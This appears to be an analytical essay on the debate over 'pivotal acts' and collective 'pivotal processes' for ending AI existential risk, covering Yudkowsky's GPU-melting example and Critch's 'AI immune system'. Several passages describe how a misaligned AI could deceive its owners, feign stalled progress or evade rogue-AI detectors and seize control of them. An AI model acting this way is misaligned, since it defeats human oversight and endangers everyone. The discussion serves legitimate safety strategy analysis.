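# The objection that collective routes to ending AI risk are hopes rather than plans

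## What it would mean to end the risk, and what a plan must say

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that an AI system destroys humanity or permanently disempowers it. People who take this risk seriously disagree about how it would end. Some think it will end only when someone takes a single decisive step that leaves nobody able to build a lethal AI. Others put their hopes in a slower collective effort through regulation, professional norms and international institutions. The first group objects that the collective route is a hope rather than a plan, because its supporters specify no mechanism that would stop anyone from building a lethal AI, no final arrangement that the effort leads to, and no sign by which an observer could tell that it had worked.

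The objection's main proponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, who have all worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Those who answer it include the AI researcher Andrew Critch, advocates of regulation and, more recently, people who write detailed proposals for international agreements, including MIRI staff.

The *acute risk period* is the usual name for the time during which some group could build an AI that destroys or permanently disempowers humanity. Some writers use the phrase more broadly. LessWrong, the forum where much of this argument has taken place, has a wiki entry called *Acute Risk Period* that also counts the danger of nuclear war. This section uses the narrower sense.

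In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) explained most clearly why one might want the acute risk period to end, rather than only want AI to be safer. It reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. Nobody yet knows what the best future would look like, and MIRI expected anyone who tried to settle the question in a hurry to make catastrophic mistakes. So humanity first needs a stable period in which to work it out without time pressure, and that can't begin until the acute risk period is over. MIRI thought somebody would need a new technology to end the risk period. The most likely way to get one soon enough was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do, which a careful project would apply to a small set of science and engineering tasks. MIRI added that it knew of no project careful enough to be trusted with this.

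### Why one safe AI would not be enough

If a responsible company builds a very capable AI that behaves well, a less responsible company could still build another one the following year. Yudkowsky (2022) set out this argument in four steps in *AGI Ruin*.

The hardware for building AI, mostly the specialised chips known as GPUs, is everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. Yudkowsky estimated that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be too, and weaker groups will follow. If all the strong developers hold back together, they only delay the deadline. He allowed one exception, a complete worldwide stop to progress in computer hardware and software.

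Building an AI that is safe because it is weak does not help either. He remarked that a sponge is very safe too, but building one does not prevent a competitor from destroying the world six months later. The leading developer therefore has to use its AI for some very large task that stops everybody else. The fourth step is that no easy version of that task exists. An AI too weak to be dangerous could do only things that people can nearly do already, and people can't currently stop all their rivals, who are about equally capable and don't want to be stopped.

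Yudkowsky gave no derivation for his estimates of two years and five developers. His fourth step rests on a general argument about power and on the failure of people who had looked for a safe, weak and sufficient act to find one. Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend), replied within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He doubted that a decisive act by an aligned AI is the only way to keep dangerous systems from being built. But he agreed that powerful AI has a good chance of disempowering humanity, and that the world might well respond in a totally unproductive way even if everyone accepted the risk. So one can reject Yudkowsky's conclusion without having much faith in governments.

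Yudkowsky's exception deserves more attention than he gave it. A worldwide *halt*, an enforced stop to the development of more capable AI and not just a slowdown, would be a collective measure. In 2022 he said nobody was close to achieving one. But if a halt could be sustained, his own reasoning would not require a decisive act by any single developer.

Both a halt and a decisive act are hard to discuss because of the *Overton window*, the range of policies that mainstream politics treats as open to discussion. Joseph Overton, a senior vice president at the Mackinac Center, a think tank, developed the idea in the mid-1990s. The center's *Lehman Talks Overton* still explains it in his sense, that politicians can support only what a large part of society already considers legitimate. The window can move. *What Is the Overton Window*, also from the center, gives the example of drunk driving,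 where campaigners worked for decades before tough penalties became law in all 50 American states, and where a politician who now proposed weaker ones would be very unpopular.

Yudkowsky claimed in *AGI Ruin* that every known act strong enough to end the danger lies outside the Overton window and will stay there. This is why he says he doesn't actually advocate his usual example, destroying all the world's GPUs. People who favour collective routes tend to reply that the window moves. The drunk-driving case supports them, but it also helps the objectors, because that change took decades and there may not be that much time.

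### What counts as pivotal

The objectors call a sufficiently large step a *pivotal act*, meaning a single action, usually taken with the help of a powerful AI, that ends the acute risk period or greatly raises the chance of a good outcome. Yudkowsky wrote the entry *Pivotal act* in 2015 for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Its current version, now also on LessWrong, defines pivotal acts as “actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later”.

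He also marked the term as "guarded", meaning that he expected people to stretch it and wanted to make that harder. For example, a funder worried about human extinction offers grants for AI safety, and an applicant wants to write a paper about robotic trucks and unemployment because they are sure they can finish it. Asked what this has to do with extinction, the applicant answers that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Even if every link is true, the paper is only one small influence among thousands on how friendly nations are, and the grant pays for work that universities would have done anyway.

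By contrast, Yudkowsky described an AI of limited abilities that scans fifty human researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, giving them about 190 years of work in a week. The copies might still fail to solve alignment, so the act would not by itself save anybody. It would still count as pivotal because the researchers would no longer be racing the rest of the world and would have practically unlimited time to check their work.

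"Pivotal" originally covered anything that would settle the far future, including an AI that killed everyone. This caused confusion because destroying the world looks much easier than saving it, so people gave wildly different answers to questions such as "how hard are pivotal acts?" depending on which kind the speaker meant. In November 2021, with Yudkowsky's agreement, the Arbital entry changed to match existing usage. "Pivotal act" now refers only to the good events, and "existential catastrophe" to the bad ones.

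This entry's best way to sort cases is to picture a dealer turning over cards from a deck. Most cards are ordinary, but a few are aces, which stand for superintelligences, AIs far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a fatal one. The dealer keeps turning over cards until an ace comes up or another card stops the deal for good.

If ten aces are left in the deck and only one is red, the chance that the first ace to appear is red, which is the good outcome, is 10%. Shuffling in fifty more ordinary cards or dealing more slowly makes the game last longer but leaves the chance at 10%. Replacing eight of the black aces with red ones raises it to 90%. An event with that effect is pivotal, although the game goes on and could still end badly. An event that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is, in Yudkowsky's judgment,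 highly desirable but not pivotal, because the players are still in essentially the same game. He drew no exact line between pivotal and non-pivotal events.

Delaying AGI does not by itself end the risk. Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, complained that people had begun to apply the term to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter who defended the concept replied that delay can qualify if it comes with some way of using the extra years to reach a good outcome. Raemon reported that several people who had been calling delay pivotal seemed surprised to learn of this requirement.

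Regulation does poorly by the same standard. A law in one country that obliges companies to report large AI projects slows only the companies in that country. An agreement among a handful of laboratories to test their systems before release might prevent a disaster or two, but laboratories outside the agreement would carry on as before. Arbital's list of examples counts even a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies as a borderline case. Nearly every measure that a parliament or a standards body could realistically adopt will therefore fall far short of the standard when judged alone.

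But measures can also be judged together. If forty measures each added one percentage point, they would raise the chance from 50% to 90%, though none of them would be pivotal. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, based his alternative on this possibility. A *pivotal outcome* is the changed state of the world that an act is meant to produce, and a *pivotal process* consists of many actions by many institutions that together produce it. Critch agreed that humanity needs to change course, but he objected to relying on one actor for the whole change. He did not promise that a pivotal process would succeed.

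One of the main cruxes of the dispute is whether small contributions add up. In the comments under Raemon's post, a critic of the term "pivotal act" compared AI to a nuclear power plant, which engineers make safe through many layers of protection that keep one failure from spreading, and hardly ever through one heroic intervention. The critic thought the idea of a pivotal act creates an artificial gap between actions that count and actions that don't. Raemon had some sympathy with this but maintained that many vague plans sound helpful and may not get anyone out of the acute risk period, even when combined. The power plant comparison works well when the layers fail independently. Forty measures that all depend on the same rival government keeping its word are closer to one measure, so the first thing a reader needs to know about any such collection is whether its measures can fail independently.

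### Three questions for any proposal

The objection becomes a usable test if one asks three questions of every proposal. What steps, taken by which actors, would stop people from building dangerous AI (the *mechanism*)? Under what lasting arrangement would the risk be over or held down (the *end state*)? What observable result would show that the proposal has worked or failed (the *success criterion*)?

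In a hypothetical block of forty flats, most tenants heat their rooms with old paraffin stoves, any one of which could burn the building down. One tenant proposes that the owners install central heating by October, that an inspector then visit every flat and take the stoves away, and that new leases forbid them. The mechanism is the installation, the inspection and the lease, and it is clear who does what. The end state is a building without open flames. The success criterion is forty signed inspection sheets, so if there are only thirty-nine in November, the proposal has so far failed. Another tenant proposes that everyone take fire safety more seriously and that neighbours share good practice. This is sensible advice and may even prevent a fire, but it gives nobody a specific task, leaves the stoves in place, and gives the tenants no way to agree a year later on whether they followed it.

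The first proposal can still fail if the owners refuse to pay or the man in flat twelve refuses to open his door. How specific a proposal is and how likely it is to work need separate judgments, because a specific proposal can be hopeless even when a vague one happens to do some good. But a specific proposal lets the neighbours foresee that the man in flat twelve might refuse, and argue about it beforehand.

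A plan sets out who will do what, and in what order, to reach an end state, and preferably what they will do if a step fails. Several other things can be mistaken for plans. "No more fires" is a goal, because it gives an end state but not a way to reach it. "They'll get rid of the stoves once one flat has burned" is a prediction. It may be correct, but nobody is committing to do anything. Smoke alarms, extinguishers and clear staircases are a list of useful measures. Somebody could carry out each of them tomorrow, but the list doesn't include any claim that together they end the danger.

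The objectors have had trouble with these distinctions themselves. Some readers mistook MIRI's 2017 chain of reasoning, from a good future back to a careful AGI project, for the organisation's own plan. In the discussion under *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, a member of MIRI explained that most of it concerned what AGI developers and the world would probably need to do. It was a conditional prediction of the most likely way things will have gone if they turn out well. Its end state was the stable period, which an unnamed technology would bring about.

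## The "AI immune system" and the replies to it

MIRI's reasoning left open who would use the unnamed technology that ends the acute risk period. Some people who worried about AI thought the first laboratory to build a safe AGI should use it to shut down all the others. Critch, who had heard this from dozens of people, argued against it in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, which he posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2022.

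Critch kept hearing the argument that, because one safe AGI does not prevent other groups from building a lethal one, the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. He agreed about the danger and that somebody has to deal with the other projects. But he wanted to say that the world, rather than the first group, allows those projects to continue.

That small change lets other people do the stopping. Critch expected that a company on its way to AGI would develop other surprising capabilities. It could demonstrate these to neutral, influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and they could then help to bring in regulation. No one would have to wait for AGI and then act alone and by force.

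In the post, Critch used "force" to mean hacking into competitors' systems, destroying their chips with tiny robots, running mass media campaigns to shut them down, or threatening to do such things. Much of his argument was that intending to use force does harm before anyone acts. A laboratory that plans this has to hire people who can tolerate it. Other institutions will not want to work with such people, and as the team grows its members will stop trusting one another. If they obtain a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them. Competitors will learn of the plan from staff who change jobs. They will then fear for their property and even their safety, and race harder. The AGI that carries out the attack might also be deceiving its owners.

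Critch thought humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in emergencies, when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. He suggested devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse and do not need a nuclear explosion. He objected only to AGI companies planning and building them.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that people who talk about pivotal acts picture a world like the present one, in which they worry about extinction and most organisations don't. Telling them that this is a job for the United Nations doesn't help if they have no way to make the United Nations care. "“Humanity should do X” is not a plan," the commenter wrote. In an edit to the comment, the commenter acknowledged that Critch had addressed this point by proposing to show evidence to outsiders. The commenter now thought that advocates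 of pivotal acts were not committing the fallacy Critch had alleged, and were simply much more pessimistic than he was about gathering evidence and persuading global institutions.

### Critch's example

In June, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch described an "AI immune system" as an example of what many actors might achieve together. The whole internet, including satellites and connected household devices, would become "way more secure", and a network of non-nuclear pulse emitters would physically shut down any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI agents. One institution could impose all this by itself, but Critch imagined several states and companies sharing the work, with some designing and building the emitters and others installing them in various jurisdictions.

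Critch asked readers to take it for granted that the outcome would be pivotal. He said the example needed a lot more detail and improvement to be adequate, and that he wanted to discuss only how such an outcome comes about. He agreed with Yudkowsky that no AI weak enough to be safe could do the job, and took this as a reason not to ask any single actor to attempt it.

Critch's example has an end state, a permanent network that guards against rogue AI, though the objection does not give him credit for it. He specified what the emitters do, but not how the network recognises a rogue AI or which state or company takes the first step. He also gave no success criterion, and one would be hard to supply. If the network never fired, that could be because there were no rogue AIs or because it was failing to notice them.

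### Yudkowsky's questions

Yudkowsky replied in the comments, mostly by asking questions. He asked what "way more secure" meant and suggested it might mean that AGIs with superhuman security skills have rewritten the world's software so that nobody can break into it, even through physical flaws in the chips. On that reading, someone must already have an AGI that everyone trusts to rewrite their software, which is most of the problem the immune system is meant to solve.

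Another commenter, who had spent a career on hardware and software systems, thought this exaggerated the difficulty. Engineers can already build machines that outsiders cannot practically break into. They give the machine one fixed job, no means of running new code and very few inputs. A satellite can have a computer like that. But a third participant pointed out that a machine that looks for rogue AI can't be so simple, because it has to examine whatever other computers send it, and someone has to keep its methods up to date.

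This participant described a problem with each kind of detector. An imprecise detector that triggers easily will shut down everybody's computers, while one that rarely triggers can miss a rogue AI. A precise detector that nobody updates would have to be right from the start about AIs that do not yet exist. Updating it gives attackers a new target, the people and systems that send the updates. The engineer sketched a layered design to limit these dangers but doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" described any definite behaviour.

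Yudkowsky also asked about the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters and monitor every computer. Critch had written of several states and companies, so the dictatorship was Yudkowsky's inference, though an understandable one. If each state runs the emitters on its own territory and decides for itself what counts as rogue, the network protects the world against every AI except those that a government chooses to spare, which may well include the most powerful ones. If a common authority decides instead, it can disable any computer on earth. That authority might answer to a council or a court, so it need not be a dictatorship, but Critch would have to describe the council or court.

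The harshest questions were about countries that refuse to have their computers monitored: what violence they would suffer, whether AI drones would kill leaders who opposed the scheme so as to spare civilians, who would control the drones, and whether the regime would stay friendly to its own citizens. The engineer raised a similar problem on technical grounds. As far as he or she knew, a non-nuclear pulse device still needs an explosive warhead, so the network would in effect launch missiles, and a false alarm would send one at somebody who had done nothing. If a network in the United States flagged a suspected AI in China or Russia, it would be firing into another country. The engineer's design therefore had a person review every alarm before anything fired, which helps with false alarms but does not persuade China or Russia to accept a missile strike.

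Yudkowsky ended by explaining that he talks about burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such steps are. He wrote that things sound less frightening when people leave them vague, and cited George Orwell's essay *Politics and the English Language*, which attacks the use of vague phrases to defend brutal policies. He added that Critch might have a less frightening proposal, but that nobody could tell until Critch made a less vague one.

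### Bensinger's reasons for not searching among processes only

Rob Bensinger's reply was longer and milder. He welcomed the idea of pivotal processes, and wrote that humanity should obviously choose one if it turned out to be the most promising option. He also wanted acts less destructive than burning all GPUs, and proposed one that involved emulations of human researchers. He objected to ruling out pivotal acts in advance, and gave four reasons.

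He guessed that something more local and more like a single act would be necessary, even if it was less extreme than destroying every GPU. He thought the problem was already so hard that nobody should rule out any of the remaining options. He feared that proposals with many steps and many actors would come to resemble Rube Goldberg machines, absurdly complicated contraptions whose extra parts hide the essential one and make flaws hard to find. He also feared that committees would slow down projects that might otherwise have succeeded.

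These reasons are not equally strong against Critch. The claim that an act will probably be necessary is the point in dispute. The advice to keep options open is good, but, as Bensinger accepted, it applies to processes as much as to acts. His worry about complicated plans comes closest to the complaint that the collective route is vague, but it also covers plans that spell out every step and are so long that nobody can see which step is supposed to save the world.

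Bensinger cared at least as much about what people feel free to say. He thought humanity was endangering itself partly because everyone asked which opinions were respectable and too few people stated their real ones. He argued that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act should not make the subject harder to discuss, because if the need does arise, everyone's survival depends on somebody having thought it through. This does not answer Critch's point that a laboratory that intends a pivotal act frightens its rivals. But most of the harms Critch listed come from planning such an act inside a company, not from discussing it on a forum.

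### Four claims in one objection

Critics who call the collective route a hope make at least four claims, and describing the route more fully would not answer all of them.

Yudkowsky argues in his closing remark that nobody can judge a vague proposal. To know whether one proposal is less dangerous than another, a reader has to know what each would do and to whom. Critch's description of the immune system leaves this out, so nobody can tell whether it is less dangerous than burning all GPUs. The premises are true, and Critch had admitted that details were missing, but the conclusion applies to only part of Critch's comparison between two ways of reaching the same outcome. A reader can judge the rest without a blueprint. A company that plans to disable its rivals' computers will alarm them more than a negotiation among governments would, however the emitters are designed.

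Without details, a reader can't judge whether a collective route exists at all. One commenter therefore thought the debate had to centre on specific outcomes, because the advantages of a collective route are moot without a good concrete example. The commenter could see why the world would be safe after a pivotal act that left nobody else with the hardware to build AGI, but knew of no equally concrete collective process. More detail would fully answer this objection. It might show that the proposal is terrible, but people could then at least judge it.

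Another claim is that the vagueness hides coercion. Any arrangement that reliably stops dangerous AI everywhere must at some point overrule someone who refuses. Leaving this out makes a description sound gentler, so sounding gentler than destroying GPUs is no evidence that the immune system would be gentler. This argument is sound if the premise about refusal is true, and it very probably is, because one refusing country with enough chips would make it true.

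The accusation is less fair when aimed at Critch. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* he openly wanted humanity to have weapons against the hardware of an irresponsible nation, and his concern was who should hold them. When a state disables a computer on its own territory under a published law, it uses force, but the owner can foresee this and perhaps appeal, which a company's secret attack would not allow. A fuller description would make the use of force clear and leave readers to decide how much they can accept.

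One reader of the exchange went further and suggested that perhaps no practical strategy can end the danger without steps outside the Overton window. A single counterexample would refute that. Critch's example does not, because firing at equipment in a country that objects is well outside the window. Still, the failure of one proposed counterexample is weak evidence for a claim about every possible strategy.

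The comment about the United Nations makes a third claim, that the collective route gives the task to no one. A plan needs somebody who can carry it out and has a reason to do so. "Humanity" cannot take instructions, and the people who give the advice have no influence over the institutions that could, so the advice changes nothing. This objection is right about the bare sentence "humanity should do X" but only partly right about Critch's April proposal, because he named an actor and a step when he proposed that an AI company demonstrate surprising capabilities to influential outsiders. He did not specify which outsiders, which capabilities would be enough, what rule the outsiders should then adopt, or what happens if they do nothing.

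A fuller description could fill those gaps and still fail, since naming the United Nations does not make it willing to act. The commenter's edit described the disagreement over whether it would become willing as one about pessimism. Another commenter on the April post gave some reason to think that willingness can change quickly. A shock such as the Covid pandemic may change officials' priorities, even though it doesn't make them cleverer. Someone who had met the American drug regulators before the pandemic, and had factories and emergency trial designs ready, would have won approval for a vaccine much more easily. This is a better model for the collective route than a general appeal to humanity because it gives particular people something to do now, though they also need a shock that leaves enough time afterwards.

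A comment in the same thread applies the complaint to pivotal acts. The commenter wrote that people who call on AI laboratories to act alone, but have little influence over them, may get the worst of both worlds, because such talk does harm and is of little use to anyone. The complaint is therefore about the distance between those who recommend an action and those who could take it. Another commenter described a trade-off between technical ability and political power. A group with unlimited amounts of either could do without the other, but no such group exists, so any realistic strategy needs some of both. Critch liked this framing.

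The remaining claim is that the immune system would not end the acute risk period, because that requires stopping every group from building a lethal AI. It reacts to equipment that already appears to be running a rogue AI, and a sufficiently capable AI could avoid looking rogue until it was ready to protect itself. The commenters suggested that an AI might still look like an ordinary research project while it gathered resources, move to machines out of range of the emitters, or take over the decision about when to fire.

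This is the strongest of the four replies to the example, and it is the one Critch asked readers to set aside. He was entitled to do so for the sake of his argument about acts and processes, but this left the collective side without any case of a process that leads to safety, which was what his opponents most wanted to see. A longer description of the immune system might answer this reply or confirm it. In the comments, each detail people added made the immune system look less sufficient and more alarming. That result doesn't carry over to every process. For example, a scheme that controlled the supply of chips before anyone trained a dangerous AI would not have to recognise one afterwards.

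### Whether piecemeal change is safer

Critch preferred a process, even without a finished example, for two reasons. He thought it was safer because states and companies can introduce the change piece by piece, without altering the whole world at once. He also thought it was easier because nobody alarms others by trying to transform the world alone, and nobody has to staff a laboratory with people who think like villains. He granted that involving more actors requires more coordination.

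Bensinger answered that a "safer" choice may be less likely to *cause* a bad outcome, or less likely to be *followed* by one. Early in the Covid pandemic, for example, the American drug regulator prevented people from using tests it had not approved. This reduced the risk of harm from bad tests, but the lack of tests did far more harm. Bensinger was mildly sceptical that avoiding pivotal acts would make particular AI projects less dangerous, and much more sceptical that it would make humanity safer overall. He expected an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of the first group learning how to build one, unless a pivotal act or process came first. He also expected careful groups to be slower than careless ones, so extra procedures at that stage would handicap the careful ones further.

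Bensinger and Critch were partly talking about different times. Bensinger said he strongly supported sane, non-adversarial ways of slowing the whole field before AGI arrived. He feared delaying a careful project that was already building and deploying an AGI. Critch's April proposal applies before AGI, while companies are still surprising outsiders with lesser capabilities. Bensinger's objection to delay therefore applies only if outsiders fail to act in time. The careful laboratory would then be in the situation he described, and Critch's only advice to it was not to act alone.

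Another commenter doubted that a laboratory's prior intentions matter much. The commenter argued that once the laboratory has an aligned AGI, it can ask the AGI whether to act alone or with others, and a good adviser will talk it out of a bad preference. This doesn't answer Critch's worry about the years before the AGI exists, when staff leave, rivals hear of the laboratory's plans and everyone speeds up. The commenter expected rivals to foresee that the AGI would decide, and so not to care about the laboratory's stated intentions. That is a lot to expect of competitors who can't tell whether the laboratory's AGI is aligned.

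Piecemeal change works best when each piece is useful alone. Better security for ordinary computers protects whoever adopts it, but emitters in one state aren't much use alone, because a rogue AI needs only one place to run. If the network needs twenty states with large numbers of chips, and each has an independent 95% chance of joining, the chance that all twenty join is about 36%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the process can fail even when each state is very likely to cooperate. Critch's reasons for thinking the process safer are good, but they don't help if the last two states stay out.

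### Small shifts and sudden jumps

The most fundamental reply to the objectors came from a commenter who thought the idea of a pivotal act had narrowed their view. This was apparently Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, since comments there link to an essay of his that makes the same case. He argued that the definition excludes the question of which small shifts would *in aggregate* move the equilibrium. For example, he imagined a process with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers per year to take safety seriously. Nobody would call that pivotal, and he complained that people caricature such ideas as Rube Goldberg machines.

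An equilibrium here is a situation that persists because nobody gains by behaving differently. The present one rewards companies for moving fast. If enough developers, customers or insurers changed their behaviour, carelessness might stop paying, and the rest would follow without anyone forcing them. As a rough test using Kulveit's numbers, suppose that each year a fifth of the developers who are still careless change their ways. About a third would remain careless after five years and about a tenth after ten. If one careless developer is enough to end the world, even that tenth is fatal, and the process has only delayed disaster. On the equilibrium view, the process may not have to run for ten years, because the holdouts lose their investors or staff once the majority has changed. Kulveit did not specify how many developers must change before the rest follow, or why a reckless group with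 its own money would change its behaviour once others had.

Bensinger denied that he had caricatured the other side's position. He wrote that more steps make a plan harder to analyse and give it more places to fail, so complexity is a drawback to weigh against the benefits, like any other. He also rejected the suggestion that he favoured pivotal acts as a gamble by people who expect to lose anyway, and compared a pivotal act to a particular key for a particular lock. Kulveit gave planned pivotal acts a 2–5% chance of being the solution. Bensinger gave the same chance that, if the future is saved, processes will be how it is saved. He proposed that both camps publicly encourage people to take both options seriously.

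Kulveit traced the disagreement to whether people expect AI to change smoothly or in jumps. In *Continuity Assumptions*, published a few days before Critch's June post, he had argued that many disputes about AI safety depend on this. People who expect jumps think an AI is either too weak to be dangerous, and then useless for the hard problems, or strong enough to help and lethal by default. They also see acts as either weak or pivotal. People who expect continuity think there will be systems in between. An AI might be fairly general but still bad at planning to kill everyone, or might begin to deceive people while it is still clumsy at it. Researchers could catch that clumsy deception, learn from it and use it to convince others. They would probably have more than one chance to get alignment right.

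Critch's hopes depend on this second picture, because his outsiders change their minds when they see surprising capabilities that are not yet fatal. If AI went from harmless to lethal in one step, they would see no such capabilities in time. Kulveit also thought that in a continuous world politics would become strange well before AI became uncontrollable, so people should not assume that governments will keep behaving as they do today. That supports Critch against Yudkowsky's low expectations of politicians, although the change may also make politics worse.

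Bensinger denied that his views came from a general taste for jumps. He argued that AGI is an invention, and that inventions go from not working to working. Nobody expects a washing machine to be a smooth continuation of a chariot. He also thought that the ability to reason well in one science carries over to the others, because physics, chemistry and biology use the same mental operations and humans evolved no special faculty for any of them. These two beliefs imply that AGI will arrive as a sudden and dangerous change, and that people will then have to act quickly. Kulveit replied that people find such arguments persuasive partly because of an intuition they already hold, and he pointed out that the objectors expect sudden change in several different places at once. This suspicion is fair, but it also applies to people with a taste for smooth curves, who will find arguments for them.

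Judging by the comments under the essay, the speed of AI progress seems to matter more than its smoothness. One commenter imagined a new algorithm that goes from the level of a small child to superintelligence in 24 hours. Its progress would be continuous, but hardly anyone would have time to use it. Kulveit replied that the developers could still watch for warning signs and stop before the dangerous level, perhaps because an earlier, smaller disaster had taught them to. Another participant objected that a misaligned AI might pretend to have stopped improving until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

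Much of Yudkowsky's case also holds if AI progress is continuous. The commenter with the 24-hour example pointed out that Yudkowsky can accept that capabilities grow gradually and still maintain that an AI becomes able to kill everyone before it becomes able to help anyone perform a pivotal act. Kulveit replied that people should stop thinking in terms of pivotal acts and try to keep the world as it is now, with no single AI able to kill everyone. The commenter doubted that this was feasible, because defenders would have to be ready in time for engineered plagues, attacks on power grids, manipulation into nuclear war and many other threats, while laws and mistrust of their own AIs held them back.

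The commenter expected AI to take perhaps a year or two, rather than 24 hours, to get from the level of a small child to superintelligence. The commenter thought most of those two years would be wasted, because the safety problems would have no easy solutions and competition would rule out a pause, but that having thirty years would make the situation very different. Kulveit thought there was a decent chance of stopping near the human level even if the process took only two years, because AIs that had become good at manipulating people might frighten the public before they became more dangerous.

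## Melting all GPUs: the same questions put to decisive acts

Yudkowsky told Critch that nobody could judge a proposal until its author made it less vague, and he offered his own talk of burning all GPUs as an example of plain speaking. The act does sound concrete, since anyone can picture a world in which the chips have melted and no laboratory can train an AI. It is also the best-known pivotal act, so it is fair to ask the three questions about it, although Yudkowsky never proposed that anybody carry it out.

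### An example chosen because it is unrealistic

In late 2021 Yudkowsky explained why he had chosen melting all GPUs as his example. He expected any sufficient act to cause outrage, so he looked for one that had the right strength but was plainly not what he would do. Microscopic machines that found and melted every GPU on earth would have to work in the open world, among people, bacteria and power stations, without harming any of them. Getting an AI to build such machines and use them for nothing else would take an enormous amount of alignment work. He had another act in mind that he thought would be easier to align, but it was also outside the Overton window, and he did not describe it.

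In *AGI Ruin* he called burning all GPUs a "mild overestimate" of how powerful an act has to be. If the estimate were exact, he wrote, burning the GPUs would be the smallest act that suffices, and he could no longer say that he didn't advocate it. He also used the example to test other people's ideas, asking how a method could align an AI able to shut down every GPU in the world. Usually it then became clear that either the AI its inventor had in mind couldn't do anything so big, or the AI could and the method would not control it.

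One reader asked whether the disclaimer that Yudkowsky only favoured something equally extreme had ever calmed anyone. Another said it did calm them, because the indirection marks the discussion as theoretical. A bigger difficulty is that nobody can compare an undisclosed act with an immune system or anything else. Yudkowsky may have had good reasons for not disclosing it, since governments and competitors can prevent an act they have read about, but this left everyone else to argue over an example he considered wrong.

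These remarks date from 2021 and 2022. MIRI has since turned to advocating a treaty for a worldwide halt, so the remarks are a poor guide to what Yudkowsky would recommend today.

### Why Yudkowsky leaves the steps to an AI

"Melt all GPUs" describes a result but not the steps by which a laboratory with a new AGI would achieve it. Yudkowsky argued that those steps must be missing.

People in Yudkowsky's circle had long looked for a *weak pivotal act*, one that an AI could perform while still too weak to be dangerous, but that would keep other groups from destroying the world a year later. In *AGI Ruin* he claims that no such act exists, because people who could work out how to stop equally capable rivals would not need to wait for AI. So whoever performs the act must rely on a system that can do things its builders could not have worked out, and such a system is too capable for weakness alone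 to make it safe. He compared it to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its operators actively maintain the properties that keep it from melting down.

He also doubted that anyone could limit the AI to that one task. The methods an AI finds for solving the intended problems tend to work on other problems too. For example, nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

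The argument explains why a proponent can't simply list the steps, but two of its premises are open to doubt. First, something may be beyond people today because it would take too much labour, in which case a very large number of AI workers of ordinary ability might be enough. Second, the claim that both sides are about equally capable fits one AI company facing other AI companies, but not a government facing a company on its own territory, because the government is much stronger and can close a data centre without AGI.

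Leaving the steps to an AI also has a drawback, which commenters later discussed. One pointed out that supporters of pivotal acts mostly hope to use a narrow AI that is brilliant at one branch of engineering and not much good at anything else, rather than an all-powerful superintelligence. Another replied that a narrow AI can't be left to work out a plan for the whole world, so its owners would have to supply the details, which are probably horribly complicated. A proponent can leave the steps blank, as Yudkowsky's example does, and accept a more general, more dangerous AI, or can choose a narrower AI and fill in more of the steps.

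### New chips, other chips and slow factories

Yudkowsky specified that melting the GPU farms counts as pivotal only if the machines also prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. He said this would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock", whereas destroying only the existing chips would cause a short and expensive delay.

The value of a delay depends on how soon one expects disaster. In November 2021 people also discussed destroying every chip factory on earth. One participant thought that the world ten years later would be different but not obviously better. Another answered that someone who expected AI to kill everybody within six months to two years should call those ten years pivotal, because they would give people five to twenty times as long to solve alignment.

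Commenters found gaps in the rule about networked GPUs. CPUs can do much of the same work. One commenter remembered a paper in which a CPU farm kept up with the GPUs of its day, although the paper came from Intel, which makes CPUs. The same commenter expected chip designers to study how the machines identified forbidden chips and then design an AI chip that passed as permitted. Another commenter asked how the machines would recognise a computer at all, and what they would do about computing projects that run on volunteers' home computers. This person thought it would be fairly easy to set civilisation back a generation, and at least possible to found a religion that forbids thinking machines, but really hard to destroy only some computers.

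The reply was that a group with such machines could make further moves. That is probably true, because a swarm that can find GPUs could also be sent after ordinary processors. But the act would then become a permanent worldwide inspection of hardware that has to keep up with everyone who tries to evade it, much as Critch's network would need constant updates. The commenter who raised the issue of processors also pointed out that destroying more computers would slow AI further but do more harm to the economy, since people use those computers to run their supply chains.

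Yudkowsky's rule is still easier to check than Critch's. An inspector can count networked GPUs, but nobody has a settled way to tell whether a computer "appears" to be running a rogue AI.

Another commenter, who had worked on hardware and software systems, doubted that any AI could act quickly enough. In their experience, thinking of a solution took less than 1% of the effort and building it took the rest. Standard electronic parts took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive in normal times, and some took more than a year during the chip shortage. When prototypes fail, their builders have to order new parts, and meanwhile staff talk and competitors start to wonder. The commenter's example of a successful attack on hardware was Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Its makers, probably two states, knew exactly which machines they were attacking and by the best estimate destroyed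 about 10% of them, whereas a pivotal act has to reach every competitor.

This objection also weakens the case for hurrying. The commenter thought a hostile AI would be held back by the same slow factories before it could act on its own, which would give everyone else time to notice it. But Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable AI would soon find a way to do without human infrastructure.

### The government at the door

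One participant in the 2021 discussion asked whether a major government would back the team. If not, the nearest authority would arrest the team as soon as the GPUs began to melt, seize the AGI and put it to other uses.

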